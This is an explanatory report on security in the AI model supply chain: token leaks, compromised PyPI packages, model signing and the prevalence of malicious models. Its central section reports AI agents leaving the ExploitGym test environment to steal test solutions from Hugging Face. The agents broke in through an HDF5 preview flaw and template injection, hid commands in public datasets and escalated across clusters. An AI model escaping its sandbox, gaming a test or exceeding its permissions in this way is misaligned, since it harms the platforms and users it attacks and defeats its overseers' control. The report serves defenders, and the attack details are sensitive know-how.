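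Some of the tokens were of an old type that Hugging Face had withdrawn. They no longer gave write access, but Lanyado used one to download a private Microsoft model after making a small change to Hugging Face's Python library. Hugging Face closed this gap after his report, and many of the affected organisations revoked their tokens the same day.

The search is now three years old, so its totals don't show how many tokens are exposed today, but people still find them. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, a researcher describes finding a working Hugging Face key in a public GitHub repository and using it to run a model at the owner's expense. This is a single case, and the researcher stopped after the first success.

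Tokens also leak from private systems. Malware can copy them from a developer's computer or from the systems that build and publish software. The attackers who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained some of the platform's own service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Attacks on AI developers' packages

Lanyado's test showed that an outsider could have taken over famous models, but no one appears to have publicly confirmed a criminal takeover of a model publisher's hub account. Attackers may have taken over accounts unnoticed, particularly if they only read private files.

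The closest known case involves Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published a malicious version of the company's Python package, `mistralai`, in May 2026 during a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages. The malware was in this package, which programs use to call Mistral's models over the internet, and not in the models themselves. It ran when a program imported the package.

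In December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Ultralytics, a Python library for recognising objects in images. The library had almost 60 million downloads at the time (Schneier, 2024, *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*). The project used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. The attacker exploited a known flaw in this setup to run commands during the build, and placed the code in the build's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. The project's own pipeline then added the code to the release. The code installed a cryptocurrency miner (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*).

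The first malicious Ultralytics version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Two days later the attacker published two more versions, this time bypassing the pipeline and using an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked.

Investigators could tell the two rounds apart because PyPI stores attestations, signed records of which pipeline published a file. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first round had valid attestations, so the attacker must have tampered with the source code or the build. The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. An installer that required an attestation would have rejected the second round but accepted the first.

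On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The code in LiteLLM's source repository remained clean. The token was exposed because LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, which the attackers had compromised on 19 March. LiteLLM is an attractive target because companies that use it often give it their keys for several AI services.

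The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. The second version also added `litellm_init.pth`, a Python start-up file with the same extension as some PyTorch models. Python can execute this file every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on this attack puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, much less than PyPI's figure. PyPI's figure is probably right, because at the usual 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, and PyPI counted 119,000. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used pinned versions.

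Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that moved from Trivy to npm packages, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. Three days later it reached `telnyx`, another Python package. PyPI explains that such campaigns spread by stealing tokens from people who install the malware, some of whom publish packages of their own. The same could happen to model publishers who install these packages.

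**LiteLLM, October 2026.** LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, with isolated environments for different steps, but attackers succeeded again in October. In May an employee had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool. Jensen and Wang (2026) trace three stolen GitHub tokens to this mistake in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

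*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second person to approve each release is little help if the attacker can act as both people. The package was on PyPI for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

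### Protecting the account

Hugging Face offered five main account defences in 2025:

| Defence | What it does | What gets past it | Availability on Hugging Face in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Requires a code or a physical key as well as the password | A stolen token, because programs using one don't log in | Optional |
| Fine-grained tokens | Limit a token to chosen repositories and actions | Misuse within those limits | Default for new tokens |
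| Secret scanning | Looks for passwords and tokens in uploaded files | Tokens stolen from a computer or published on another site | Automatic |
| Single sign-on | Makes an organisation's members log in through their employer's system | A stolen company login or a token already in use | Paid plans |
| Audit logs | Record actions such as changes to members and settings | An attack that nobody looks for | Paid plans |

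By default, publishers get automatic scanning but no second login step. Fine-grained tokens are safer only if their owners choose narrow permissions, and older tokens with broad access may still be in use. Techzine reported that Hugging Face advised all customers to replace their tokens and switch to fine-grained ones after it revoked some tokens used by Spaces in 2024.

PyPI is stricter about logins and has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the beginning of 2024. That did not stop the March attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers already had a token. PyPI now recommends Trusted Publishing, in which the build service receives a new token for each release. The token expires soon afterwards, so a thief has to use it almost immediately. But this would not have stopped the first round of the Ultralytics attack, because the attacker controlled the build.

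Registries can also limit what a stolen token can change. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Before that, an attacker could have added a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. On Hugging Face, a publisher can add a commit to a model of any age.

Scanning for exposed secrets is useful only if someone revokes the secrets it finds. LiteLLM failed to do this in May. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when people publish them on GitHub.

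### How model signing works

If an attacker gets past the account defences above, model signing still helps users detect changed files. It attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. Git hashes alone can't do this, because an attacker's commit also gets a valid hash.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works with any type of model file:

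1. **Hash the files.** The publisher's program calculates a hash of every file to be covered, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. **Write the manifest.** The program lists each file with its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes each entry as a file's path paired with its hash, so the manifest also records where every file belongs.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher can use a private key, which they must keep secret for as long as it is in use. Alternatively, they can sign with an identity through Sigstore, a free public signing service. They log in with an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate expires within minutes, and the publisher can discard the key after signing.
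4. **Record the signature.** Sigstore adds the signature to a public log whose past entries nobody can change without detection. Publishers can search the log for signatures made in their name that they didn't authorise. Publishers who use their own keys can skip this step.
5. **Verify before loading.** The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature. The user also has to state which identity or key they expect.

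The last check is essential because anyone can make a valid signature. Suppose Meta signs a model with an identity at its own company, and a thief steals a Hugging Face token with write access to the repository. If the thief changes a line in `config.json`, the file no longer matches the manifest. If they correct the manifest, it no longer matches Meta's signature. They can sign the new manifest themselves, but the signature will carry the wrong identity. Their remaining option is to delete the signature, which works against anyone whose program loads unsigned models.

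Signing therefore protects well against a stolen hub token, provided the thief can't also sign. It would also reveal changes made by the hub or by someone who had broken into it. Signing takes little work, most of which is reading and hashing the files.

### What a signature misses

A signature does not show that a model is safe. The creator of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed every file, and the signature check would have succeeded for anyone who accepted `Open-OSS` as the publisher. An honest publisher may also sign a model without knowing it has a backdoor.

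An attacker who steals the signing key or the account behind the identity can sign as the publisher. The public log may reveal this, but only if the publisher checks it, and some users could already have loaded the model by then. An attacker who compromises the publisher's pipeline can do the same without stealing a key. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. The following month, the company replaced its stored signing key with short-lived identity certificates for its releases. This removes a key that someone could steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could probably still use it to sign malicious versions.

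Easier signing can weaken the separation between the two accounts. Google and OpenSSF tested a system on Kaggle that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's hub identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that most users would not notice the process. Publishers would be much more likely to sign if it took no extra work. But the hub login would then authorise the signature as well as the upload, so someone who stole it could presumably publish a malicious model with a valid signature. The signature would still protect users from changes made after the upload.

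The signature also has to cover more than the weights, or an attacker can alter the chat template without invalidating it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack of this kind and concluded that signing and checking the whole set of files would prevent it. The researchers add that publishers on open hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates and configuration as files that people should be free to edit.

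### Converted models

A developer's signature doesn't cover a GGUF conversion made by someone else. The converter can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made it, and a dishonest converter could sign a backdoored version too.

A user could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the results byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face provide enough information to do this. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for it. These details affect rounding during conversion, so two honest people can convert the same model and get different files.

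Some conversions can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat eight conversions from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the model cards, they could not reproduce any files in the most common format, Q4_K_M. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used in each part of the network, seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors and five matched on Arm processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

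Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of everything they used, including the original weights, the settings and the build environment. This provenance record would show how the file was made as well as who published it. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and expose a converter who had secretly changed the weights. This check would not catch the quantisation attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which an honest conversion of specially prepared weights produces the harmful behaviour.

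### Who signs and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. Nvidia has signed all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) guides companies on adopting signing in stages.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign commits with a personal key, but researchers who checked in 2023 and 2024 found signed commits in fewer than 2% of models. Signing is more common in ordinary software, where *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion public commits. The figures are only roughly comparable because one counts models and the other counts commits.

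Checking models has made less progress than signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies running models still had to set up a way to verify downloads themselves. Red Hat distributes a tool for Kubernetes that can check a model's signature before the program using the model starts, but administrators have to install it and mark the programs it should cover.

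## Can an uploaded file compromise the platform itself?

An uploaded file can compromise a hub because the hub opens many files on its own servers. In July 2026 a malicious dataset let attackers run code inside the systems that operate Hugging Face's live site. Within 13 hours they had spread from one program to several groups of internal machines.

### Why hubs open strangers' files

Users expect a hub to do more than store and distribute files, and the extra services make it harder to protect. Hugging Face shows the first rows of a dataset in the browser, so a program called a worker has to open and read the dataset. Hugging Face has also converted older models to safer formats. It offers hosted inference, which means running uploaded models for people who don't own a powerful graphics processor, and it builds and runs Spaces.

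All of these services give attackers an opening. Some data formats can contain references to other files, and a preview worker may follow them. A conversion service must load the old file before writing a new one, which is dangerous if the old file is a pickle. Hosted inference loads whole models, and researchers at the security company Wiz found that such services often run untrusted pickle models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Attackers can run code in Spaces without exploiting a flaw, because Spaces are designed to run users' code.

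A malicious model on a hub's server may run next to other customers' models, on a machine that holds the hub's own credentials. The hub therefore has to assume that some uploads will run hostile code, and isolate that code from everything valuable.

### Three cases from 2024

Hugging Face ran a bot that converted pickle models to safetensors. It sent the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. In early 2024 HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over the conversion service and steal the bot's token. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an attacker could then have sent pull requests in the bot's name and replaced other people's models. Owners would have had little reason to suspect these requests, because the bot's job was to make their files safer.

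Wiz researchers uploaded a private model with a hidden payload and ran it on Hugging Face's hosted inference service. The payload opened a reverse shell, which the researchers used to contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can fetch its own credentials. With those credentials and common Kubernetes misconfigurations, they gained access to other customers' models, datasets and Spaces.

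Wiz also ran code through the instructions for building a Space. From there, it could reach a poorly protected store of ready-made containers, where an attacker could have altered other customers' software. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems. Wiz warned in TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* that many companies that run customers' code would have the same difficulty isolating customers from one another.

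Developers can give a Space passwords and tokens for other services, which Hugging Face stores as "secrets". In May 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and suspected that someone had read some of these secrets, so it revoked some Spaces tokens. Its announcement did not explain how the intruder got in, so it is unclear whether an uploaded file was to blame.

### How a dataset opened the way in

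The attackers in July 2026 turned out to be the OpenAI agents that had left a test environment. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and set out to steal them.

Hugging Face first announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), then published a much more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary of the second report covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered many of them from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

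Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face. The Italian IT company noze gives a daily count in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The 3,779 actions on 9 July mostly prepared the attack from elsewhere. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

As a first step, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and confirmed that the accounts had write access, according to a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents also tried to make a preview worker contact the cloud metadata service for them, but, as Elastic notes, the worker could only fetch data from approved web addresses. This restriction did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

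The agents got at those files through HDF5, a format that scientists use for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file doesn't have to contain all its data. It can instead give the path to another file and tell the reader to take the numbers from there, a feature called external raw storage. The attack on 11 July had three steps:

1. An agent uploaded a valid HDF5 dataset that referred to files on the worker's computer.
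2. The worker opened the dataset to prepare a preview. The HDF5 software followed the references with the worker's permissions.
3. The preview service returned the contents of those files as if they were rows of the dataset.

This gave the agents the worker's source code and environment variables, which included production credentials. They had not yet run any code on the worker.

They did so later that day through a template injection. A dataset can include metadata describing where its pieces are, and Hugging Face's loader processed parts of this metadata with Jinja, the language also used for chat templates. The loader ran Jinja without a sandbox, so an expression in the metadata could run system commands. One agent confirmed this without running a command, and soon afterwards an agent used the method to run one.

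The agents then installed a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, it checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. To a monitoring system, this would have looked much like ordinary traffic between Hugging Face's own services. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 workers.

### From one worker to several clusters

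The workers ran in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by Kubernetes. After gaining control of a worker, the agents requested the credentials of the machine running it from the metadata service, as Wiz had done in 2024. They then used Kubernetes' own functions to obtain more tokens and became administrators of at least one production machine.

A configuration mistake then gave the agents much wider access. Hugging Face had a shared tool for connecting to its clusters, and someone had wrongly placed the tool's account in a group with unlimited rights. According to noze, the agents stole the account's credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July and became administrators across several clusters. OpenAI describes narrower access, saying the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a privileged container in another. Both describe an intrusion that had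 spread well beyond the preview service.

The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. They could use it to make new valid tokens, so revoking the stolen ones would not have shut the agents out. A stolen key for the company's private network let them connect from outside, and noze reports that they reached 181 devices.

On 13 July, OpenAI's agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code, opened a draft pull request and made the automatic build system send a test signal to an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach a release. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

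Most of what the agents tried failed. Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira said that every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This helps explain why the damage was small, but an attacker who wanted to delete or encrypt data could have used the same access.

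### What the agents accessed

Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets related to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test. Two quoted copies of its report both give that number but describe the datasets differently. The copy skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* states that they held solutions to the tests. The copy Schneier quoted on 3 August says only that their names and files suggest a connection to the tests.

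Some of this material left the platform's control. According to OpenAI, an agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The agents also read a database belonging to the preview service, including records of users' searches. Hugging Face's network logs showed no bulk copying, according to noze, but Dubach rightly cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data could still have gotten out.

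Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which is the most important finding for people who download models. It also found that its published software packages and container images matched their expected hashes. noze pointed out that no independent investigator had confirmed these findings at the time of the July report. OpenAI's later account supports the finding about software releases, but OpenAI is not a neutral party.

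The agents also exposed Hugging Face's secrets to other people. They had stored tools and stolen data in public repositories, and HiddenLayer's monitoring system found two of these repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company retrieved 510 files, including a working Amazon cloud credential, platform tokens, a database password with no expiry date and 55 internal configuration files. Any visitor could have downloaded these files. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not describe anyone else using them.

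Hugging Face's second account corrected or completed the first in several places:

| Subject | Disclosure of 16 July | Report of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | A dataset loader that ran remote code | An HDF5 dataset that made a worker return local files |
| Time | "Over a weekend" | 9 to 13 July, including preparations |
| Attacker | AI agents using an unknown model | OpenAI models |
| Customer data | Assessment not finished | Five datasets and some search records |
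| Software supply chain | "Verified clean" | The agents had write access, but a review found no unauthorised changes |

The correction about the first way in is useful to anyone who runs a similar service. The earlier version suggested that a platform could protect itself by refusing to run code from datasets, but a worker that ran no such code would still have exposed its credentials.

OpenAI reports that its agents changed a private repository and started a build. So the supply-chain finding in Hugging Face's review probably means that no such change remained or reached its users, since the agents' branch was only temporary.

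### Detection, repairs and the models that refused to help

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack. According to noze, nobody connected the alerts in time because the system had given them too low a priority. An AI-assisted monitoring system eventually linked them, and the security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July.

Hugging Face then closed both routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters and blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

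The investigators had to work through thousands of commands, many of them encrypted. They first tried using leading commercial models, which Hugging Face later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers.

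The model helped the team decode the agents' messages and list the stolen credentials. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of those credentials. Because the team ran the model locally, the attack data, which contained live credentials, never left the company.

Providers of hosted models have difficulty telling investigators from attackers, because both may submit the same code and claim to be investigators. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an emergency.

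### Was HDF5 at fault?

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, replied in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that the format had worked as documented. It said that external raw storage was an intentional feature dating back to version 1.0.0, and that the attack was "not an HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF5 library can open only what the program using it has permission to open. The HDF Group called the problem a "confused deputy", the usual term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

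This is a fair description of the file-reading attack. A researcher who opens their own data on their own computer may need the feature, and the library cannot detect that a file came from a stranger. Hugging Face knew where its datasets came from, and it fixed the problem by changing its own software.

But the feature was easy to overlook. A developer who writes a preview service may reasonably expect a data file to contain its data, and few would read the whole specification for exceptions. The HDF Group's director, Heber (2026), accepted part of this criticism and wrote that "working as designed" did not settle the matter. Heber wants a separate mode for untrusted files that blocks outside resources by default. This mode would protect services even if their developers had never heard of external storage, as long as they knew to switch it on.

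OpenAI's August report describes a second HDF5 technique, which made a worker return a small piece of its memory from beyond the data it was supposed to read. Returning memory this way is normally a programming error, not a documented feature. OpenAI did not say whether the error was in the HDF5 library or in other software the worker used, and Heber's statement, which covers what was known on 30 July, does not address it.

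### A new kind of attacker or an old mistake?

Hugging Face presented the intrusion as the work of a new kind of attacker, saying in its first disclosure that autonomous AI attacks were "no longer theoretical". Axios also contrasted the intrusion with earlier attacks, in which criminals had used AI for single tasks such as writing code or phishing emails.

Others thought that this distracted from an ordinary security failure. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the main fact was that a malicious dataset could run code on a worker (remote code execution, or RCE) and reach the internal clusters from there. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agents had not invented a wholly new method of hacking, though the way they combined several flaws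 and kept going stood out to him.

Wiz's 2024 research strongly supports the sceptics, because the agents took much the same route as Wiz's human researchers had two years earlier, though through a different service. Hugging Face also wrote in its second report that the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have exploited them.

The agents' speed better supports the opposing view. In the eight and a half hours that HiddenLayer could observe, they found three ways to take over a machine and built four systems for controlling compromised machines. HiddenLayer estimated that a human team would normally spread this work over weeks or months. The agents could also try thousands of ideas that led nowhere, whereas human attackers choose which ideas are worth their time.

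The agents also carelessly repeated steps that had already worked, once using the same exploit on six copies of a program within six minutes. HiddenLayer suggested that several instances might have been working in parallel, which fits OpenAI's later account of separate test runs sharing credentials and techniques. At Hugging Face, all this activity produced so many weak signals that the successful steps were hard to pick out, even though it should have made the attack easier to spot.

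The two sides differ more in emphasis than in what they would do. Fixing the ordinary flaws the agents needed would have stopped them. But a company can no longer count on an obscure mistake staying unnoticed for years, or on having days to react after someone finds it. Willison concluded that the best models, without their usual safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists.

### Isolating the services that open files

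No platform can find every flaw in every program that reads files, so it also has to limit what an attacker gains from one. Each step of the July attack depended on access that the preview service did not need or that someone had granted too broadly:

| What the agents used | What would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| A worker that followed file paths in an HDF5 dataset | Rejecting outside references, and letting the worker open only the uploaded dataset |
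| Production credentials in the worker's environment variables | Keeping credentials out of any program that opens strangers' files |
| A loader that processed dataset metadata as a template | Reading the metadata as plain text, or running Jinja in its sandbox |
| The cloud metadata service | Blocking access to it from containers |
| A shared tool with unlimited rights | A separate account for each cluster, with only the rights it needs |
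| A readable key for signing identity tokens | A separate service that signs tokens without revealing the key |

The HDF Group recommends similar restrictions for other HDF5 features that can reach beyond the file, including plugins that the library loads while reading and links to other files. It also suggests that inspection tools list such references without following them.

A platform could go further and split the preview service into two programs. One would fetch the dataset and publish the result. The other would run in a virtual machine with no credentials, where it would open the file and return plain rows of data, and the machine would then be deleted. A malicious dataset could still falsify its own preview, but it could steal nothing unless it also broke out of the virtual machine. Starting a new virtual machine for every dataset would take time and money on a hub with a million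 datasets, which is probably one reason platforms share workers between customers.

Hosted inference and Spaces are harder to isolate. A large model takes a long time to load and occupies expensive graphics processors, so the platform has good reason to keep it running. Many Spaces need internet access and passwords to work. The most important measure for these services is to separate customers from one another, so that a malicious model or Space can reach only what its own developer put there.

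Restricting a worker's network traffic to approved sites might not have stopped the agents, because they sent their commands through Hugging Face's own public datasets. A program that only reads a file it has already received can run without a network connection.

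## How common are malicious models?

Models that would harm the person who loads them are rare. In two 2026 studies, researchers ran large numbers of models from Hugging Face and found harmful behaviour in about one in 2,600 and one in 3,400. Much larger figures are also in circulation, mainly because people have counted four different things:

- files in a format that could carry code, whether or not anyone has put any there
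- files that a scanner has flagged
- demonstrations, in which a researcher or hobbyist has added working but usually harmless code
- files that someone made to harm whoever loads them.

More than half of all model files on Hugging Face were once in the first group. The last group may make up a few in every 100,000 uploads.

### Formats that could carry code

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. These held 22,834 model files, 59% of which used a format the researchers considered unsafe. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined almost the whole site that July and found that more than 55% of models used the pickle format.

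The two percentages are similar, but the teams disagreed about which formats are unsafe. Casey and colleagues included ONNX and NumPy files, which Zhao and colleagues classed as secure. To make an ONNX file run code, Casey and colleagues had to hide the code in the file's metadata and then execute it with a separate command. An attacker would have to persuade the victim to run that command.

Casey and colleagues also inserted a test payload into 10,528 files, and it ran in 96% of them. This shows that the formats accept code, but an attacker would still need to publish an altered copy or take over the publisher's account.

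Both studies are now out of date. Hugging Face had about 760,000 models in mid-2024, a quarter of today's number, and recent publishers use pickle much less.

### What scanners flag

By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face. The company's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or nearly 4% of the repositories. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, the company found 3,354 that used functions that can run code.

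Most scanner warnings about models are false alarms. JFrog (2025) reviewed every model that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a commercial reason to stress this, but other researchers have found much the same. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 recent models, of which 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious.

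Many of the false alarms come from `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs system commands, but ordinary models use it too. JFrog's example is a YOLO model, which recognises objects in images and uses `getattr` to find one of its own calculation steps. Zhao and colleagues found that `getattr` made up 91% of 4,639 potentially dangerous items in models and dataset scripts. They checked what it was fetching and found no malicious use.

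In early 2025, more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face carried its weaker warning label, "suspicious". One was a legitimate model with 3 million monthly downloads. JFrog warned that users were learning to ignore the label, which would make them more likely to miss the few malicious models that carried it.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from early 2024, reported about 100 models with harmful payloads. It said that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers to show that they could run code, such as one that opened the calculator on a Mac. According to Ars Technica's 2024 article *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog considered 10 of the 100 "truly malicious".

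The intent behind a working attack can be unclear. An account called baller423 uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with different addresses, in models from an account called star23. The page for one of these models carried a warning not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, but objected that a demonstration should not connect to a real server. JFrog also let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer filled with fake secrets. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command.

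Casey and colleagues ran 12,973 models and classed 14 as malicious. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". The other nine opened reverse shells, using code almost identical to baller423's. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from star23 with this kind of payload. Adding the three 2024 counts together would therefore probably count some models more than once.

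Zhao and colleagues identified 91 malicious models in all, including some proofs of concept. They also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts, which at the time ran by default when someone loaded the dataset. One script stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. Only 6,578 datasets had a loading script, so about one script in 730 was malicious, a much higher rate than for models.

The two newer studies ran the models and recorded the models' behavior. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covered PyTorch and Keras models from repositories last updated in 2025. Ali and Case tested models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026.

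| Study | Models examined on Hugging Face | Classed as malicious | Rate | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Not stated | About 100 | Unknown | Mostly demonstrations, and 10 "truly malicious" models |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 930 | Nine reverse shells and five apparent tests |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 | Attacks and some proofs of concept |
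| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, 2026 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 | Models that ran system commands or opened reverse shells |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 | Two cases of real-world malware |

Differences in method could explain much of the variation in reported rates. Zhao and colleagues included 133,058 empty repositories in their total, which lowers their rate. Hugging Face also removes many malicious models after people report them, so a scan of older repositories will miss some that a scan of new uploads would catch.

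Ali and Case's count of 41 is probably too low. In the smaller test, their system detected five of the eight malicious models that they confirmed by hand. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the true total would be about 65, though eight models are a small sample for an estimate.

Most of the 41 may still have been demonstrations. Ali and Case also ran a standard test collection of 84 "malicious" models and found that 23 did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text.

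Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate they would have expected about 16, so the difference is probably real. Researchers may prefer to try out attacks on the largest hub. The result is much weaker evidence about criminals, because at a rate of two cases of real malware per 105,000 models, the expected number among 40,000 is less than one.

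So few malicious models are reported that one attacker can change the total. The fake Qwen2 campaign in autumn 2026 involved at least 31 repositories, while Malspark's search of the whole site that November reported five malicious GGUF models.

### Flagged models in other people's software

A flagged model can do harm only if somebody uses it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models into other people's code and products. They searched GitHub for the models' names, which they took from Insights DB, a public database of Protect AI's scan results, as of January 2026. They also used Hugging Face's records to find models and Spaces built on the flagged ones.

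| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | How far they had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
| Code repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

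One of the most widely used, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Scanners had flagged 43 of all 419 derived models, but many of the others may never have been scanned.

A mention on GitHub does not prove that a program loads the model. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, 817 of the 5,040 code repositories remained. The other mentions were in tests, in other programming languages or in files that were not programs.

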